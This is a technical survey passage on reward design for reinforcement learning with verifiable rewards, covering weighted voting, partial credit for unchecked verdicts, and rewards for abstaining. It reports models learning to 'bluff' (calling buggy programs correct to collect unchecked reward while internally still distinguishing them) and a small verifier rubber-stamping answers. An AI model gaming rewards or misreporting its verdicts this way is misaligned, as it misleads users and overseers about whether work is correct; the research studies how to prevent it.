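The effect of a reward rule also depends on the model. Gupta and Joshi describe a study in which random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on MATH-500 by 21.4 points, while true labels raised it by 29.1. Llama models gained little from random rewards or got worse. Researchers disagree about the cause, but one explanation is that Qwen's training data included the benchmark. Llama may therefore be a more reliable test of a reward rule. On Llama, ResZero's average score was 1.2 points higher than zero reward's.

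### Weighting votes instead of filtering them

JURY-RL makes the whole reward depend on a single proof. A weaker check can instead influence the vote without deciding it. In *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, Liao, Röhrich and colleagues (2026) trained models on benchmark questions without using the answers. The policy wrote 64 solutions to each question, and a second model wrote a short Python program for each solution to recompute its answer. If the program's output matched that answer, the solution counted as ω votes, usually five. Otherwise it counted as one. Every solution whose answer won the weighted vote got a reward of 1.

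Suppose the check confirms only one B solution in the 5–2–1 group. B then wins with six votes to A's five. A solution keeps its single vote when its check is inconclusive, so if all eight programs crash, A wins as in an ordinary majority vote. A solution also keeps its single vote when its program returns a different answer, so the method makes no use of possible refutations.

Hard filtering would count only the confirmed solutions. If the check wrongly confirmed C, that one output would determine the label for all eight. Under soft weighting with five votes, C would only tie with A.

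This matters because the check was poor. Across three policy models, only 25% to 39% of the solutions it confirmed were right, and it confirmed only 41% to 59% of the right ones. But these figures and the check's overall accuracy of about 74% imply that a confirmed solution was nearly twice as likely to be right as an average one. A confirmation is therefore useful evidence for a vote, though far too weak to settle a question alone.

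Soft weighting beat ordinary majority voting in all 15 combinations of model and benchmark. The gains ranged from 1.5 to 2.9 points when averaged over three mathematics benchmarks. The weight mattered little, since counting a confirmed vote twice came within 0.4 points of counting it five times. Only hard filtering made the results worse.

The largest gain was on AIME 2024, where Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B rose from 15.8% to 20.8%. That benchmark has only 30 problems, so the five-point gain equals 1.5 problems. The consistency across the 15 comparisons is better evidence than the size of any one gain.

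Soft weights don't protect against every bad checker. When Liao and colleagues used a verifier with half a billion parameters, the average score was 14.3%, compared with 15.7% for ordinary voting. The small model often copied the proposed answer into its program and printed it, which confirmed whatever the policy had written. These false confirmations can change which answer wins. The model also wrote code that would not run, but under soft weighting those failures don't change the vote.

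A reliable checker helped much more. For logic puzzles in which each character either always lies or always tells the truth, the researchers replaced Python with the solver Z3. Training with Z3 raised accuracy from 52.1% to 78.5%, while training on ordinary votes lowered it to 48.6%.

### When "unknown" is a possible answer

ResZero and the weighted vote both treat a missing confirmation as information about which answer to favour. That approach has limits in logic problems where a statement may be true, false or unknown, with "unknown" meaning that the premises imply neither the statement nor its negation. If a prover failed to prove either one, the result would look the same whether no proof exists or the prover missed one.

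Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *VeriLogic*, a separate project from JURY-RL, built this distinction into the reward. The policy writes three sections before its final answer. The first argues that the statement is true and the second that it is false, each with a Lean proof if the policy claims to have one. The third argues that the answer is unknown and contains no proof. Each section has its own reward:

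$$R=\lambda_p R_{\text{path}}+\lambda_v R_{\text{ver}}+\lambda_c R_{\text{cons}}$$

The first term is 1 if the section's verdict agrees with the dataset's label, and the second is 1 if Lean accepts its proof. The third is 1 if the verdict, the proof result and the final answer are consistent. The λs are weights. The "unknown" section has no second term, so it gets no reward for two failed proofs. Its reward comes from the label and consistency terms, so the method needs labelled data, unlike JURY-RL.

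The missing term does not put "unknown" at a disadvantage, because the trainer compares each section only with the same section in the policy's other responses to the problem and applies the result only to that section's text. A separate reward for the final answer and the format applies to the whole response.

Suppose the policy correctly claims that a statement is true, but its proof fails. The first section earns λ_p for the correct verdict but nothing for consistency. If the policy instead denies that the statement is provable and answers "unknown", the section loses λ_p but earns λ_c, because the denial, the absence of a proof and the final answer all agree. With equal weights, both responses get the same reward for this section, so the correct claim earns more overall only through the other sections and the final-answer reward.

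With Qwen3-8B, the full system averaged 96.5% on six logic benchmarks, compared with 92.7% for ordinary GRPO on the same formalized problems. Much of that gain came from letting the model repair its proofs at test time. The section-by-section rewards alone reached 93.7%, and training with random rewards reached 91.9%, so the scoring rule had a small effect. Assigning the rewards to the right section mattered more, since accuracy fell to 72.8% when the researchers swapped the rewards for the "true" and "false" sections.

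The repair results also show why a failed proof is poor evidence for "unknown". As the model revised its attempts using Lean's error messages, the share of successful proofs rose from 42.3% to 76.4%, so many of the first attempts were flawed even though a proof existed. However, *VeriLogic* kept a true or false statement for training or testing only if Lean had already accepted a proof of the right answer. Its results therefore don't show how the rule handles the hardest case, true statements that the available prover cannot prove.

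## Partial pay for verdicts that no check can confirm

When a model labels a Python function "buggy" or "correct", a checker can confirm "buggy" by running the model's counterexample, an input on which the function fails, but no test can confirm "correct". If "correct" earns no reward, training gives the model no incentive to answer that way, so developers may decide to reward it without a check.

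Bottman and Oblomkov study a reward that gives *b* for "correct" on any program, *r* for "buggy" with a counterexample that the checker accepts, and 0 for "buggy" with one that it rejects. They call a "correct" verdict on a buggy program a bluff, and a "buggy" verdict with a counterexample an attempt. Like *c* in the objective *p* + *cu*, *b* is a neutral credit, but the claim it rewards may be false. In this section, *p* is the fraction of attempts the checker accepts when the program is buggy.

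### When a bluff pays more than an attempt

Take a group of *G* answers about one buggy program, of which *k* are bluffs and the rest attempts. A bluff always earns *b*, and an attempt earns *pr* on average. After the trainer subtracts the group mean, the expected advantages are

$$A_{\text{bluff}}=\frac{G-k}{G}(b-pr),\qquad A_{\text{attempt}}=\frac{k}{G}(pr-b).$$

Training therefore favors attempts when *pr*/*b* is above 1 and bluffs when it is below 1. The table shows this for *p* = 0.77, *r* = 1 and a group with four answers of each kind.

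| Pay for "correct" (*b*) | Average pay for an attempt | *pr*/*b* | Advantage of a bluff | Advantage of an attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.77 | 1.54 | −0.135 | +0.135 |
| 0.9 | 0.77 | 0.86 | +0.065 | −0.065 |

With *b* at 0.9, the developer would have to raise *r* above 1.17 for attempting a counterexample to earn more reward than answering "correct". This comparison doesn't depend on how sure the model is that the program is buggy. Even if the model is certain, "correct" earns more reward when it finds a working counterexample only 77% of the time.

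Group size does not change this threshold if the trainer only subtracts the mean. If the trainer also divides by the standard deviation, the threshold depends on the group size, the share of bluffs and how success varies between programs. Suppose the model always finds a counterexample for 77% of the buggy programs and never for the other 23%, with *b* = 0.9 and *r* = 1. In a group of half attempts and half bluffs, division gives each attempt +1 on the first kind of program and −1 on the second, averaging +0.54. Without division, each attempt gets +0.05 and −0.45, averaging −0.065. Division reverses the direction of training because it makes a gain of 0.1 count as much as a loss of 0.9.

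Bottman and Oblomkov calculate that, with groups of eight, division would lower the threshold for one of their models from a *pr*/*b* of about 1 to 0.77, the point where *r* equals *b*. They left the division out of all their runs, so this prediction is untested. A developer who uses standard GRPO can't assume the threshold is 1.

### How correct programs affect verdicts on buggy ones

The comparison above covers only buggy programs. On correct programs, answering "correct" earns *b*, while answering "buggy" earns nothing. Training on correct programs therefore makes the model more likely to answer "correct", and some of that change carries over to buggy programs.

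Let *h* be the probability that the model calls a given program buggy. The expected push from that program's group is proportional to *h*(1 − *h*) times the difference in average pay between the two verdicts. The factor *h*(1 − *h*) is zero when the model always gives the same verdict, because the group then has no contrast. Let *W*_B be the sum of *h*(1 − *h*) over the buggy programs and *W*_C the sum over the correct ones. Let *s* be how far an update on a correct program moves the verdict on buggy programs, relative to an update on another buggy program. A training step then makes the model more likely to call buggy programs buggy when

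$$W_B(\tilde p r-b)-sW_Cb>0,\qquad\text{or}\qquad \frac{\tilde p r}{b}>1+\kappa,\quad \kappa=\frac{sW_C}{W_B}.$$

Here *p̃* is the success rate of attempts, weighted towards programs on which the model still gives both verdicts. The derivation assumes each step is small and averages the effects between individual programs, so it predicts the direction of a step but not where a run will end.

For one code model, *W*_C/*W*_B was 1.04 before reinforcement learning and *s* was 0.89, which makes κ about 0.92. An *s* close to 1 means that an update shifts the verdict on all programs almost equally. The weighted success rate was 0.67, lower than the plain rate of 0.735. In terms of the plain rate, *pr*/*b* had to exceed about 2.1 for honesty to rise from the first step.

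This explains why honesty can fall before it rises. Early in training, the model learns to stop calling correct programs buggy, but it also bluffs more on buggy ones. Once it answers "correct" on nearly all correct programs, *W*_C and κ fall close to zero. Whether honesty then rises or falls depends, as before, on whether *pr*/*b* is above or below 1, provided the model still makes some attempts.

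### Where the thresholds fell

Bottman and Oblomkov tested the rule on three kinds of task. The main one used Datalog, a simple logic language in which a problem lists facts and rules and asks whether a goal follows from them. The model could support "derivable" with a proof and "underivable" with a list of everything that follows. The reward was 1 for a valid proof, 0.6 for "derivable" without one, *r* for "underivable" with a valid list, and 0 for "underivable" with an invalid one. An unsupported "derivable" corresponded to "correct" in the code task. They trained a 3-billion-parameter model on problems with proofs two or three levels deep.

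The code task used short Python functions, half of them with one planted bug, and two models of 3 and 3.8 billion parameters. The third task was GSM8K, where a 1.5-billion-parameter model could answer or say "I don't know". In that task, "I don't know" takes the place of the unchecked verdict, so a collapse means the model stops answering.

The experiments used small models on constructed tasks, and most runs lasted 100 to 160 steps. The researchers had hidden tests that could have exposed every planted bug, but did not use them to check verdicts of "correct", so each buggy program represented one whose bug real tests would miss.

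Honesty is the share of buggy programs or underivable goals that the model judges correctly or, for math, the share of problems it answers. A run "survives" if honesty ends at 60% or more and "collapses" if it ends at 20% or less. Two of the starting models below were first trained with a scheme that rewarded only valid proofs and lists.

| Task and starting model | *p* | Nearest *pr*/*b* at which all runs collapsed | Nearest *pr*/*b* at which all runs survived |
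|---|---|---|---|
| Datalog, two levels | 0.77 | 0.80 | 0.95 |
| Same, after certificate-only training | 0.86 | 0.60 | 1.10 |
| Datalog, three levels | 0.66 | 0.80 | 1.07 |
| Same, after certificate-only training | 0.77 | none | 1.07 |
| Code, Qwen2.5-Coder-3B | 0.735 | 0.95 | 2.00 |
| Code, Phi-3.5-mini | 0.708 | 0.95 | 2.00 |
| School mathematics | 0.701 | 0.78 | 0.94 |

No run with a ratio above 1 ended in a collapse. The evidence is weaker for code, where the gap between the two columns is wide and each ratio had only one run. At a ratio of 1.25, the Qwen model labeled none of the buggy programs as buggy at step 30 and 39% of them at step 100. The run would have counted as a collapse if the researchers had stopped it at step 60.

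The best evidence that *p* matters comes from two models trained with the same reward values, with *r*/*b* at 1.39. The three-level Datalog model had a *pr*/*b* of 0.92 and survived in none of three runs. After certificate-only training raised *p* from 0.66 to 0.77, *pr*/*b* was 1.07 and the model survived in all three runs. The extra training also settled the model's verdicts on derivable goals, which lowers κ, so the higher success rate may not explain the whole difference.

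In the mathematics runs at 0.78, the model abstained on at least 99% of held-out problems, including all those it had solved eight times out of eight before training. At 0.94, it still answered 94% of them.

### Why a run just below the threshold can recover

Some runs that started with *pr*/*b* below 1 survived because *p* rises during training. If the checker rewards only attempts that work, the model gets better at making them. Bottman and Oblomkov describe a race in which bluffs become more common at first, but if the ratio starts only slightly below 1, better attempts can push it above 1 before the model stops making attempts.

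To test the explanation, they ran a control that rewarded attempts at random. Each attempt earned *r* with probability equal to the starting model's *p*, whether or not it was valid. The average reward at the start was therefore the same as under the checker, but improving at attempts did not increase it. The table shows honesty at the end of each Datalog run.

| Task and *pr*/*b* | Paid by the checker | Paid at random |
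|---|---|---|
| Two levels, 0.80 | 0%, 0% | 0% |
| Two levels, 0.93 | 76%, 35% | 0% |
| Two levels, 0.95 | 85%, 68%, 78%, 83% | 0%, 1%, 0%, 0% |
| Two levels, 1.07 | 94%, 96% | 87% |
| Three levels, 0.92 | 20%, 47%, 36% | 0%, 0%, 0% |

The four checked runs at 0.95 fell to lows of between 6% and 48% before recovering. By the end, their success rate on new problems had risen from 0.77 to 0.86 or 0.87, which put the current ratio at about 1.06. Little of this came from avoiding hard problems. Late in training, the share of valid attempts was 12 points above the starting rate, and the researchers attribute about one point to the choice of problems and 11 to better answers.

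The run with random rewards at a ratio of 1.07 also survived, as the baseline predicts, because attempts still received more reward on average than bluffs. The checker therefore matters most when the ratio is slightly too low.

Near the threshold, the outcome of a single run depends partly on chance. The two checked runs at 0.93 were equally honest through step 30 and then diverged. The researchers built a simulation of the race and recorded its prediction for the three-level task before those runs finished. It gave each checked run a 4% to 13% chance of surviving and predicted that all the random-pay runs would collapse. No run of either kind survived, but honesty fell further by step 40 than the simulation had predicted.

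### Paying too much for "buggy"

According to the baseline rule, raising *r* can only help. But an update that makes the model call buggy programs buggy also changes its verdicts on correct programs. If *s*′ measures the effect in that direction, the model starts to call more correct programs buggy once

$$\frac{\tilde p r}{b}>1+\frac{W_C}{s'W_B}.$$

For both code models, this ceiling is a measured *pr*/*b* of about 2.15 to 2.2. Honesty rises from the first step only when the ratio is above about 2.1, so only a very narrow range of ratios avoids both the early dip and the damage to correct programs.

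The next table gives the final verdicts on 337 buggy and 337 correct held-out programs. Overall accuracy is the average of the two shares. The Phi run at 1.25 lasted 200 steps and the others 100.

| *pr*/*b* | Qwen: buggy called buggy | Qwen: correct called correct | Qwen: overall | Phi: buggy called buggy | Phi: correct called correct | Phi: overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 66% | 80% | 73% | 65% | 74% | 69.5% |
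| 0.95 | 0% | 100% | 50% | 3% | 100% | 51.5% |
| 1.25 | 39% | 97% | 68% | 49% | 94% | 71.5% |
| 2 | 74% | 79% | 76.5% | 66% | 78% | 72% |
| 3 | 93% | 45% | 69% | 87% | 52% | 69.5% |

At a ratio of 3, the models classified only 45% and 52% of correct programs as correct. During training, the shares had fallen as low as 13% and 30%. A developer who tracked only bug detection would have picked this ratio as the best.

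Even at a ratio of 2, overall accuracy rose by only 3.5 points for Qwen and 2.5 for Phi. These gains are uncertain because each ratio was run only once and each share has a sampling error of up to 2.7 points. The partial rewards mostly changed how readily the models labeled programs buggy, not how well they distinguished buggy programs from correct ones.

Removing correct programs from training avoids the early dip but makes the other problem worse. At a ratio of 1.25, a Qwen model trained only on buggy programs labeled 92% of them buggy by step 10, compared with 26% in the ordinary run. By step 30, it labeled every correct program buggy.

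A similar effect appears in larger models that repair code. *PreciseCoder* (Zhan, Chai and colleagues, 2026) trained models only on buggy programs and rewarded them when the repaired program passed its tests. It then asked the models to fix programs that were already correct. The share they left unchanged fell from 30.6% to 19.3% at 4 billion parameters, from 36.6% to 30.7% at 9 billion and from 31.1% to 26.9% at 27 billion.

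Adding a reward for editing only the lines that needed it raised those shares to between 46% and 52%, although training still included no correct programs. The unnecessary edits were often harmless. At all three sizes, models trained on test results alone broke fewer correct programs than the untrained models did.

Partial credit can also go to a failed attempt instead of an unchecked verdict. In *Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers*, Zouak, Boukhalfa and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model to refute false mathematical statements. One reward function gave up to 0.25 for a proposed counterexample that met the statement's assumptions and 0.10 for correct formatting, even if the example did not refute the conclusion. It also subtracted 0.30 if the model said that no counterexample existed. The other function gave a positive reward only if the conclusion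 failed on the example. Both subtracted 1 for an unreadable answer.

Both versions found counterexamples for 50% of the held-out false statements. With the prompt used in training, however, the model trained with partial credit recognized only 34% of true theorems as true, while the other recognized 65%. Zouak and colleagues attribute the gap to the partial credit. The penalty for giving up may have contributed, because only the reward with partial credit included it. Every training statement was false, so under that reward a readable but failed counterexample scored higher than saying that none existed.

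### Generous pay first, then less

Because *p* rises during training, a developer can start with a high *pr*/*b* and lower it once the model makes better attempts. Bottman and Oblomkov propose cutting the ratio once the trained model's success rate is high enough to keep *pr*/*b* above 1 with the new rewards.

On the two-level Datalog task, they trained for 100 steps at a ratio of 3 and then cut it to 0.95, calculated with the original *p*. The success rate had risen to 0.866 by then, so the actual ratio after the cut was 1.06. Honesty stayed between 89% and 99% for the next 100 steps. Bluffs returned, reached about 8% of answers on underivable problems, and then declined.

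On the three-level task, the generous phase was 200 steps of certificate-only training. The researchers then set the ratio to 0.92 as calculated with the original *p*, or 1.07 with the new one. All three runs stayed at least 67% honest and ended at 78% to 82%. When the model trained with the same reward settings from the start, honesty fell to between 4% and 15% and ended between 20% and 47%. The runs with the generous phase had 200 more training steps, which may explain part of their advantage.

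The cut-off rule may also be stricter than necessary. In one run, the generous phase gave rewards at random, so the success rate did not improve and the ratio after the cut was only 0.93. When the checker was used again, honesty dropped to 29% but recovered to 83%.

The researchers tested the schedule only on Datalog. It might be harder to use for code, where a generous ratio can make the model call correct programs buggy before the cut.

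### What remains after a collapse

A collapsed model may have lost the ability to recognize underivable goals, or it may still recognize them and answer "derivable" anyway. Before reinforcement learning, Bottman and Oblomkov trained a linear probe, a simple classifier on the model's internal activations, to separate derivable from underivable problems. To find out which had happened, they applied the probe unchanged to ten collapsed two-level models.

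The probe still ranked a random derivable problem above a random underivable one 92% to 99% of the time. But the scores of underivable problems had shifted so far that the probe, at its original cut-off, classed 55% to 98% of them as derivable. The models still contained the information needed to tell the two kinds apart but no longer used it in their answers. This supports the term "bluff", at least for this task, but does not show that the models intended to deceive. The researchers probed only Datalog models, so the code models may behave differently.

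Further training with the same rewards is unlikely to bring the honest answers back. If the model makes an attempt in one answer out of 1,000, fewer than 1% of groups of eight contain an attempt, and the rest produce no update towards attempts. Arora, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully*, prove more generally that as a model comes to choose one outcome almost every time, the ordinary update shrinks in proportion to the probability left for the other outcomes.

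They saw the same kind of collapse in a maze where an agent could try for a distant goal worth 1 or walk to a safe square that was easy to reach. A reward of 0.3 or more for the safe square made the agent go there every time, and a reward of 0.1 made it stop going there. The agent learned a useful mixture when the reward for the safe square was below its success rate at reaching the goal, which matches the comparison of *b* with *pr*.

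### What a checker alone cannot separate

A developer might want to reward an honest failed proof but not a bluff. A reward computed only from the checker's result can't distinguish them. Suppose the model answers "derivable" and gives an invalid proof. If the goal is derivable, the answer is right and only the proof failed, but if the goal is underivable, the answer is a bluff. The checker gives the same result for the same answer and proof in both cases, so the reward must also be the same unless it uses the true label.

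Bottman and Oblomkov prove that, if valid certificates always earn more reward than invalid ones, bluffing can be the higher-reward choice for at most one of the two verdicts. An unsupported "derivable" can beat an attempt at "underivable" only if it earns more than an unsupported "underivable", and bluffing "underivable" would require the reverse. A developer can therefore choose which verdict carries the risk, for instance the one where a false claim does less harm.

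When both verdicts can have certificates, rewarding only certified verdicts avoids the problem. The certificate-only Datalog runs gave a reward of 1 for a valid proof or a valid list and 0 for everything else, so *b* was 0. Honesty stayed between 90% and 99.5% throughout, and the success rate rose from 0.77 to 0.86 on two-level problems and from 0.66 to 0.77 on three-level ones.

This option is not available for ordinary code, because a verdict of "correct" has no certificate. With *b* at 0, every answer about a correct program would earn 0 and produce no update, while buggy programs would keep training the model to answer "buggy". The model would probably end up like the one trained only on buggy programs. The option is available if the model writes its code for a program verifier such as Dafny, which can certify that a program meets its specification.

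A developer who has the true label can reward a verdict of "correct" only when it is right. In *Beyond the Verdict*, Deng, Li and colleagues (2026) used this approach to train a model to judge competition programs. The labels came from official tests that the model never saw. A first version rewarded only the right verdict. Since 85% of the training programs were faulty, the model learned to favor "unaccepted" without testing anything. Its average tool calls per program fell from 4.9 to below one, and its accuracy on separate validation programs stayed between 56% and 58%.

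The final reward was 1 for a correct "accepted" verdict but only 0.05 for a correct "unaccepted" verdict without evidence. The reward for "unaccepted" rose by 0.05 if the test generator ran, 0.10 if the input was legal, 0.75 if the input broke the program, and 0.05 if the type of failure was right. With training, accuracy on a new benchmark rose from 71.4% to 87.4%, and the share of faulty programs that the judge broke across two benchmarks rose from 40.6% to 62.7%.

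This reward can still favor an unsupported "accepted". A judge that has found no counterexample can earn about 0.20 by answering "unaccepted" and submitting a legal input that doesn't make the program fail. "Accepted" therefore has the higher expected reward unless the program is more than about 80% likely to be faulty.

Deng and colleagues tested a 0.5 penalty for each wrong "accepted" verdict. On the harder problems, the share of "accepted" verdicts that were right rose from 77.8% to 81.0%, but the share of correct programs accepted fell from 76.7% to 62.9%. They left the penalty out because it would make the judge discard too many correct programs.

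### Training only on refuted outputs

The same one-sided check can score a model that writes programs or solves problems. In *Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards*, Xu, He and colleagues (2026) measured how often outputs that passed such checks were wrong. The table gives their figures for Qwen3-4B before reinforcement learning.

| Benchmark and check | Wrong outputs that the check refuted | Refuted outputs that were wrong | Unrefuted outputs that were wrong |
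|---|---|---|---|
| CodeContests, public tests | 91.3% | 100% | 20.7% |
| LiveCodeBench, public tests | 89.2% | 100% | 24.0% |
| TACO, public tests | 87.9% | 100% | 64.5% |
| ZebraLogic, format and basic constraints | 34.8% | 100% | 73.0% |
| OlympiadBench, the model checking itself | 12.5% | 95.8% | 46.3% |

Even when a check catches most wrong outputs, most of the outputs it fails to refute can still be wrong. The figures imply that about 94% of all outputs on TACO were wrong, so the 12% of wrong outputs that the tests missed outnumbered the correct ones. If training rewarded every unrefuted output, it would reward wrong programs more often than correct ones.

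Xu and colleagues therefore make refuted outputs less likely and never directly reinforce the others. The push against a refuted output fades once that output is less likely than it was under the starting model. They also multiply each group's update by its share of unrefuted outputs, so a group with four unrefuted outputs out of 16 gets a quarter of the full weight, and a group with none gets no update.

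They compared this method with GRPO, which gave unrefuted outputs a full reward, and with w-Reinforce, which gave them a small positive weight. The table shows the share of CodeContests problems that Qwen3-4B solved at least once in 1, 16 or 512 attempts.

| Training | 1 attempt | 16 attempts | 512 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25.0% | 41.2% | 51.1% |
| Full reward for unrefuted outputs | 37.2% | 43.8% | 48.5% |
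| Small weight for unrefuted outputs | 22.4% | 47.6% | 63.6% |
| Refuted outputs only | 26.9% | 50.5% | 67.0% |

Giving unrefuted outputs full reward worked by far the best for a single attempt, even though a fifth of those outputs had been wrong before training. Training only on refuted outputs worked best with 16 or more attempts, probably because it kept the model's answers more varied. On LiveCodeBench, training only on refuted outputs scored 25.3% on one attempt, compared with 26.0% for the untrained model.

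On a single prompt, giving full reward to every unrefuted output and penalizing only refuted outputs both lower the probability of a refuted output. At the start of training, with large groups and no division by the standard deviation, their average updates point in the same direction. Their results therefore probably differ because of how each method weights groups and limits repeated updates. When the tests catch most errors, these results favor full reward for a model that must get its first answer right. Training only on refuted outputs suits systems that generate many candidates and have a stronger check to choose among them.

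## Rewarding the model for abstaining

Developers can give the model an alternative to guessing by rewarding "I don't know" instead of verdicts that no test can confirm. The usual scheme gives a reward of 1 for a right answer, −λ for a wrong one and *a* for abstaining. The values of λ and *a* determine how sure the model must be before answering has a higher expected reward than abstaining.

### The abstention threshold

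Let *p* again be the probability that an answer passes, and suppose the checker always reaches a verdict. Answering then earns *p* − λ(1 − *p*) on average, which is more than *a* when

$$p>\frac{a+\lambda}{1+\lambda}.$$

| Right | Wrong | Abstain | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0% |
| 1 | 0 | 0.05 | 5% |
| 1 | −1 | −0.5 | 25% |
| 1 | −1 | 0 | 50% |
| 1 | −1 | 0.3 | 65% |
| 1 | −9 | 0 | 90% |

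The first row is ordinary RLVR, where a guess with any chance of being right has a higher expected reward than abstaining. Raising *a* and raising λ have the same effect on the threshold. *Honesty over Accuracy* (Mohamadi, Wang and Li, 2025) shows that a reward of *a* for abstaining and −1 for an error is equivalent to a reward of 0 for abstaining and an error penalty of (1 + *a*)/(1 − *a*). Shifting and rescaling the rewards in one scheme gives those in the other, so standard GRPO computes the same advantages for both.

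*On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (Chow, 1970) describes this rule for pattern recognition systems that may decline to classify an input. The system rejects an input when the probability of the most likely class is below 1 − *t*, where *t* depends on the relative penalties for errors and rejections. With the rewards above, *t* is (1 − *a*)/(1 + λ), which gives the same threshold. For a given error rate, no other rule rejects fewer inputs. But this holds only if the probabilities are exact, and a language model's confidence is often inaccurate.

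In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) apply the same reasoning to benchmarks. They prove that when a right answer scores 1 and everything else scores 0, abstaining is never the best response, whatever the model believes about the answer. Only one of the ten popular benchmarks they examined gave any credit for "I don't know". They propose stating a confidence target *t* in each question's instructions and deducting *t*/(1 − *t*) points for an error, so that answering has a better expected score than abstaining only when the model's confidence is above *t*. A target of 0.9 gives a penalty of 9. (For a target of 0.75 they list a penalty of 2, but the formula gives 3.) Their proposal is for evaluation, but several training methods use the same arithmetic.

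### What an inconclusive check adds

If the checker sometimes reaches no verdict, the average reward for answering is *p* − λ*f* + *cu*, where *f* is the chance of a fail, *u* is the chance of no verdict and *c* is the reward for an answer that gets no verdict. Suppose an answer has a 0.4 chance of passing, a 0.2 chance of failing and a 0.4 chance of getting no verdict, with λ = 1 and *a* = 0.

| Reward for an inconclusive check | Average reward for answering | Choice with the higher reward |
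|---|---|---|
| 0 | +0.2 | Answer |
| −0.5 | 0 | Neither |
| −1 | −0.2 | Abstain |

A penalty on inconclusive checks can therefore silence a model that is right twice as often as it is wrong.

If an inconclusive check is scored like a wrong answer, the model's chance of being confirmed right must exceed the threshold, rather than its chance of being right. With a threshold of 50% and a checker that reaches a verdict on 60% of both right and wrong answers, the model's true accuracy must exceed 0.5/0.6, or 83%, before answering has a higher expected reward than abstaining. With λ = 2 the threshold is 67%, and even a model that is always right would average 0.6 − 2 × 0.4 = −0.2 by answering.

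Masking avoids this problem. Answering then has a higher expected reward than abstaining when the pass rate among judged answers, *p*/(*p* + *f*), exceeds the threshold. That rate is 67% in the example. However, the model still has an incentive to avoid a verdict when its answer would probably fail.

A reward of 0 for an inconclusive check creates a similar incentive. An answer that the checker can never settle receives as much as an abstention and more than a wrong answer. Setting *c* slightly below *a* makes abstaining better than giving such an answer. In the example, answering still has a higher expected reward than abstaining for any *c* between −0.5 and 0, so a value such as −0.1 would serve both purposes.

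The experiments below hardly test outputs that the checker can neither confirm nor refute. Nearly all of them use questions with reference answers, so the checker marks each readable answer right or wrong. The closest case is the length limit in the logic-puzzle runs by Mohamadi and colleagues. A response longer than 4,096 tokens got −0.5λ, the same as any other malformed response, which is a penalty of 10 when λ = 20. If one response in ten ran over the limit, abstaining would earn more even if every finished answer were right.

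### Three fixed rewards in practice

In *TruthRL*, Wei, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested rewards of 1 for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for an error. They used GRPO to train models of 7 and 8 billion parameters on CRAG, a set of factual questions. A language model compared the answers with references. The table shows the CRAG results for the larger model, Llama-3.1-8B, when it could read retrieved documents.

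| Reward for abstaining | Threshold | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | – | 48.8% | 43.5% | 7.7% |
| −1, the same as an error | 0% | 60.3% | 39.5% | 0.2% |
| −0.5 | 25% | 57.7% | 26.9% | 15.4% |
| 0 | 50% | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% |
| +0.5 | 75% | 50.5% | 15.8% | 33.7% |

Raising the abstention reward from −1 to 0 removed about half of the wrong answers but also lowered the share of right answers by 3.7 points. On a subset of questions that almost no method could answer, the model trained with a reward of 0 abstained 84.5% of the time.

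The loss of right answers was larger without retrieved documents. Averaged over four benchmarks, the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model's right answers fell from 28.6% to 18.6% and its wrong answers from 70.6% to 12.9%.

Wei and colleagues conclude that a reward of 0 for abstaining works best, but their main score, the share of right answers minus the share of wrong ones, also counts an abstention as 0. If an abstention counted as half a right answer, the model trained with an abstention reward of +0.5 would score 51.6 and the one trained with a reward of 0 would score 49.2. The best reward therefore depends on how much the user values an abstention.

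Mohamadi and colleagues kept the abstention reward at 0 and varied the penalty for errors, λ, a method they call Reinforced Hesitation. They trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model on 80,000 puzzles about characters who always lie or always tell the truth. With λ = 0, the model almost never abstained and gave wrong answers about 15% of the time. With λ = 10, it was right more than 99% of the time when it answered, and it abstained on about 10% of the easy puzzles and more than 95% of the hard ones.

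They then trained a 4-billion-parameter model on the two hardest levels of MATH. The last column of the table gives each version's score with 10 points deducted for each error.

| λ in training | Threshold | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Score per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 88.6% | 11.4% | about 0% | −0.25 |
| 1 | 50% | 87.6% | 6.25% | about 6% | +0.25 |
| 10 | 91% | 62.9% | 2.75% | 34.4% | +0.35 |

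Going from 0 to 1 lost one right answer for every five errors it prevented. Going from 1 to 10 lost seven for every error prevented, which is worthwhile only where errors are very harmful.

High penalties also made training less stable. In the puzzle run with λ = 10, abstention on easy puzzles rose to 97% around step 80 and fell back to 10% by step 300. With λ = 20, the model ended up abstaining on everything, for an average score of 0. The model trained with λ = 10 would have averaged 0.56 with the λ = 20 penalty, so training with λ = 20 failed to find a much better policy.

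### A small change in reward and a large change in behaviour

In *Rewarding Intellectual Humility*, Jha, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) varied the abstention reward on MedMCQA, a set of multiple-choice questions from medical entrance exams. They added "I don't know" to the four options and gave a reward of 1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one. They used two models, Granite with 2 billion parameters and Qwen with 4 billion.

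| Reward for abstaining | Threshold | Granite: right | Granite: wrong | Granite: abstained | Qwen: right | Qwen: wrong | Qwen: abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 49.1% | 50.8% | 0% | 60.6% | 39.3% | 0% |
| −0.25 | 37.5% | 46.4% | 46.4% | 7% | 60.0% | 33.3% | 6.5% |
| 0 | 50% | 15% | 6% | 78% | 55.7% | 27.0% | 16% |
| +0.3 | 65% | 0% | 0% | 100% | 48.0% | 10.3% | 41% |

The threshold formula explains much of this. A model that could not tell which questions it knew would switch from always answering to always abstaining once the threshold passed its average accuracy. Granite was right 46.8% of the time before training, and its abstention rate jumped from 7% at a threshold of 37.5% to 78% at a threshold of 50%. Qwen's initial accuracy was 67.5%, just above the highest threshold tested, and it never stopped answering.

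Granite was still somewhat selective, since 71% of the answers it gave with an abstention reward of 0 were right. The test set had only about 100 questions, so each percentage has a sampling error of up to 5 points, but the jump in abstention is far too large to be noise.

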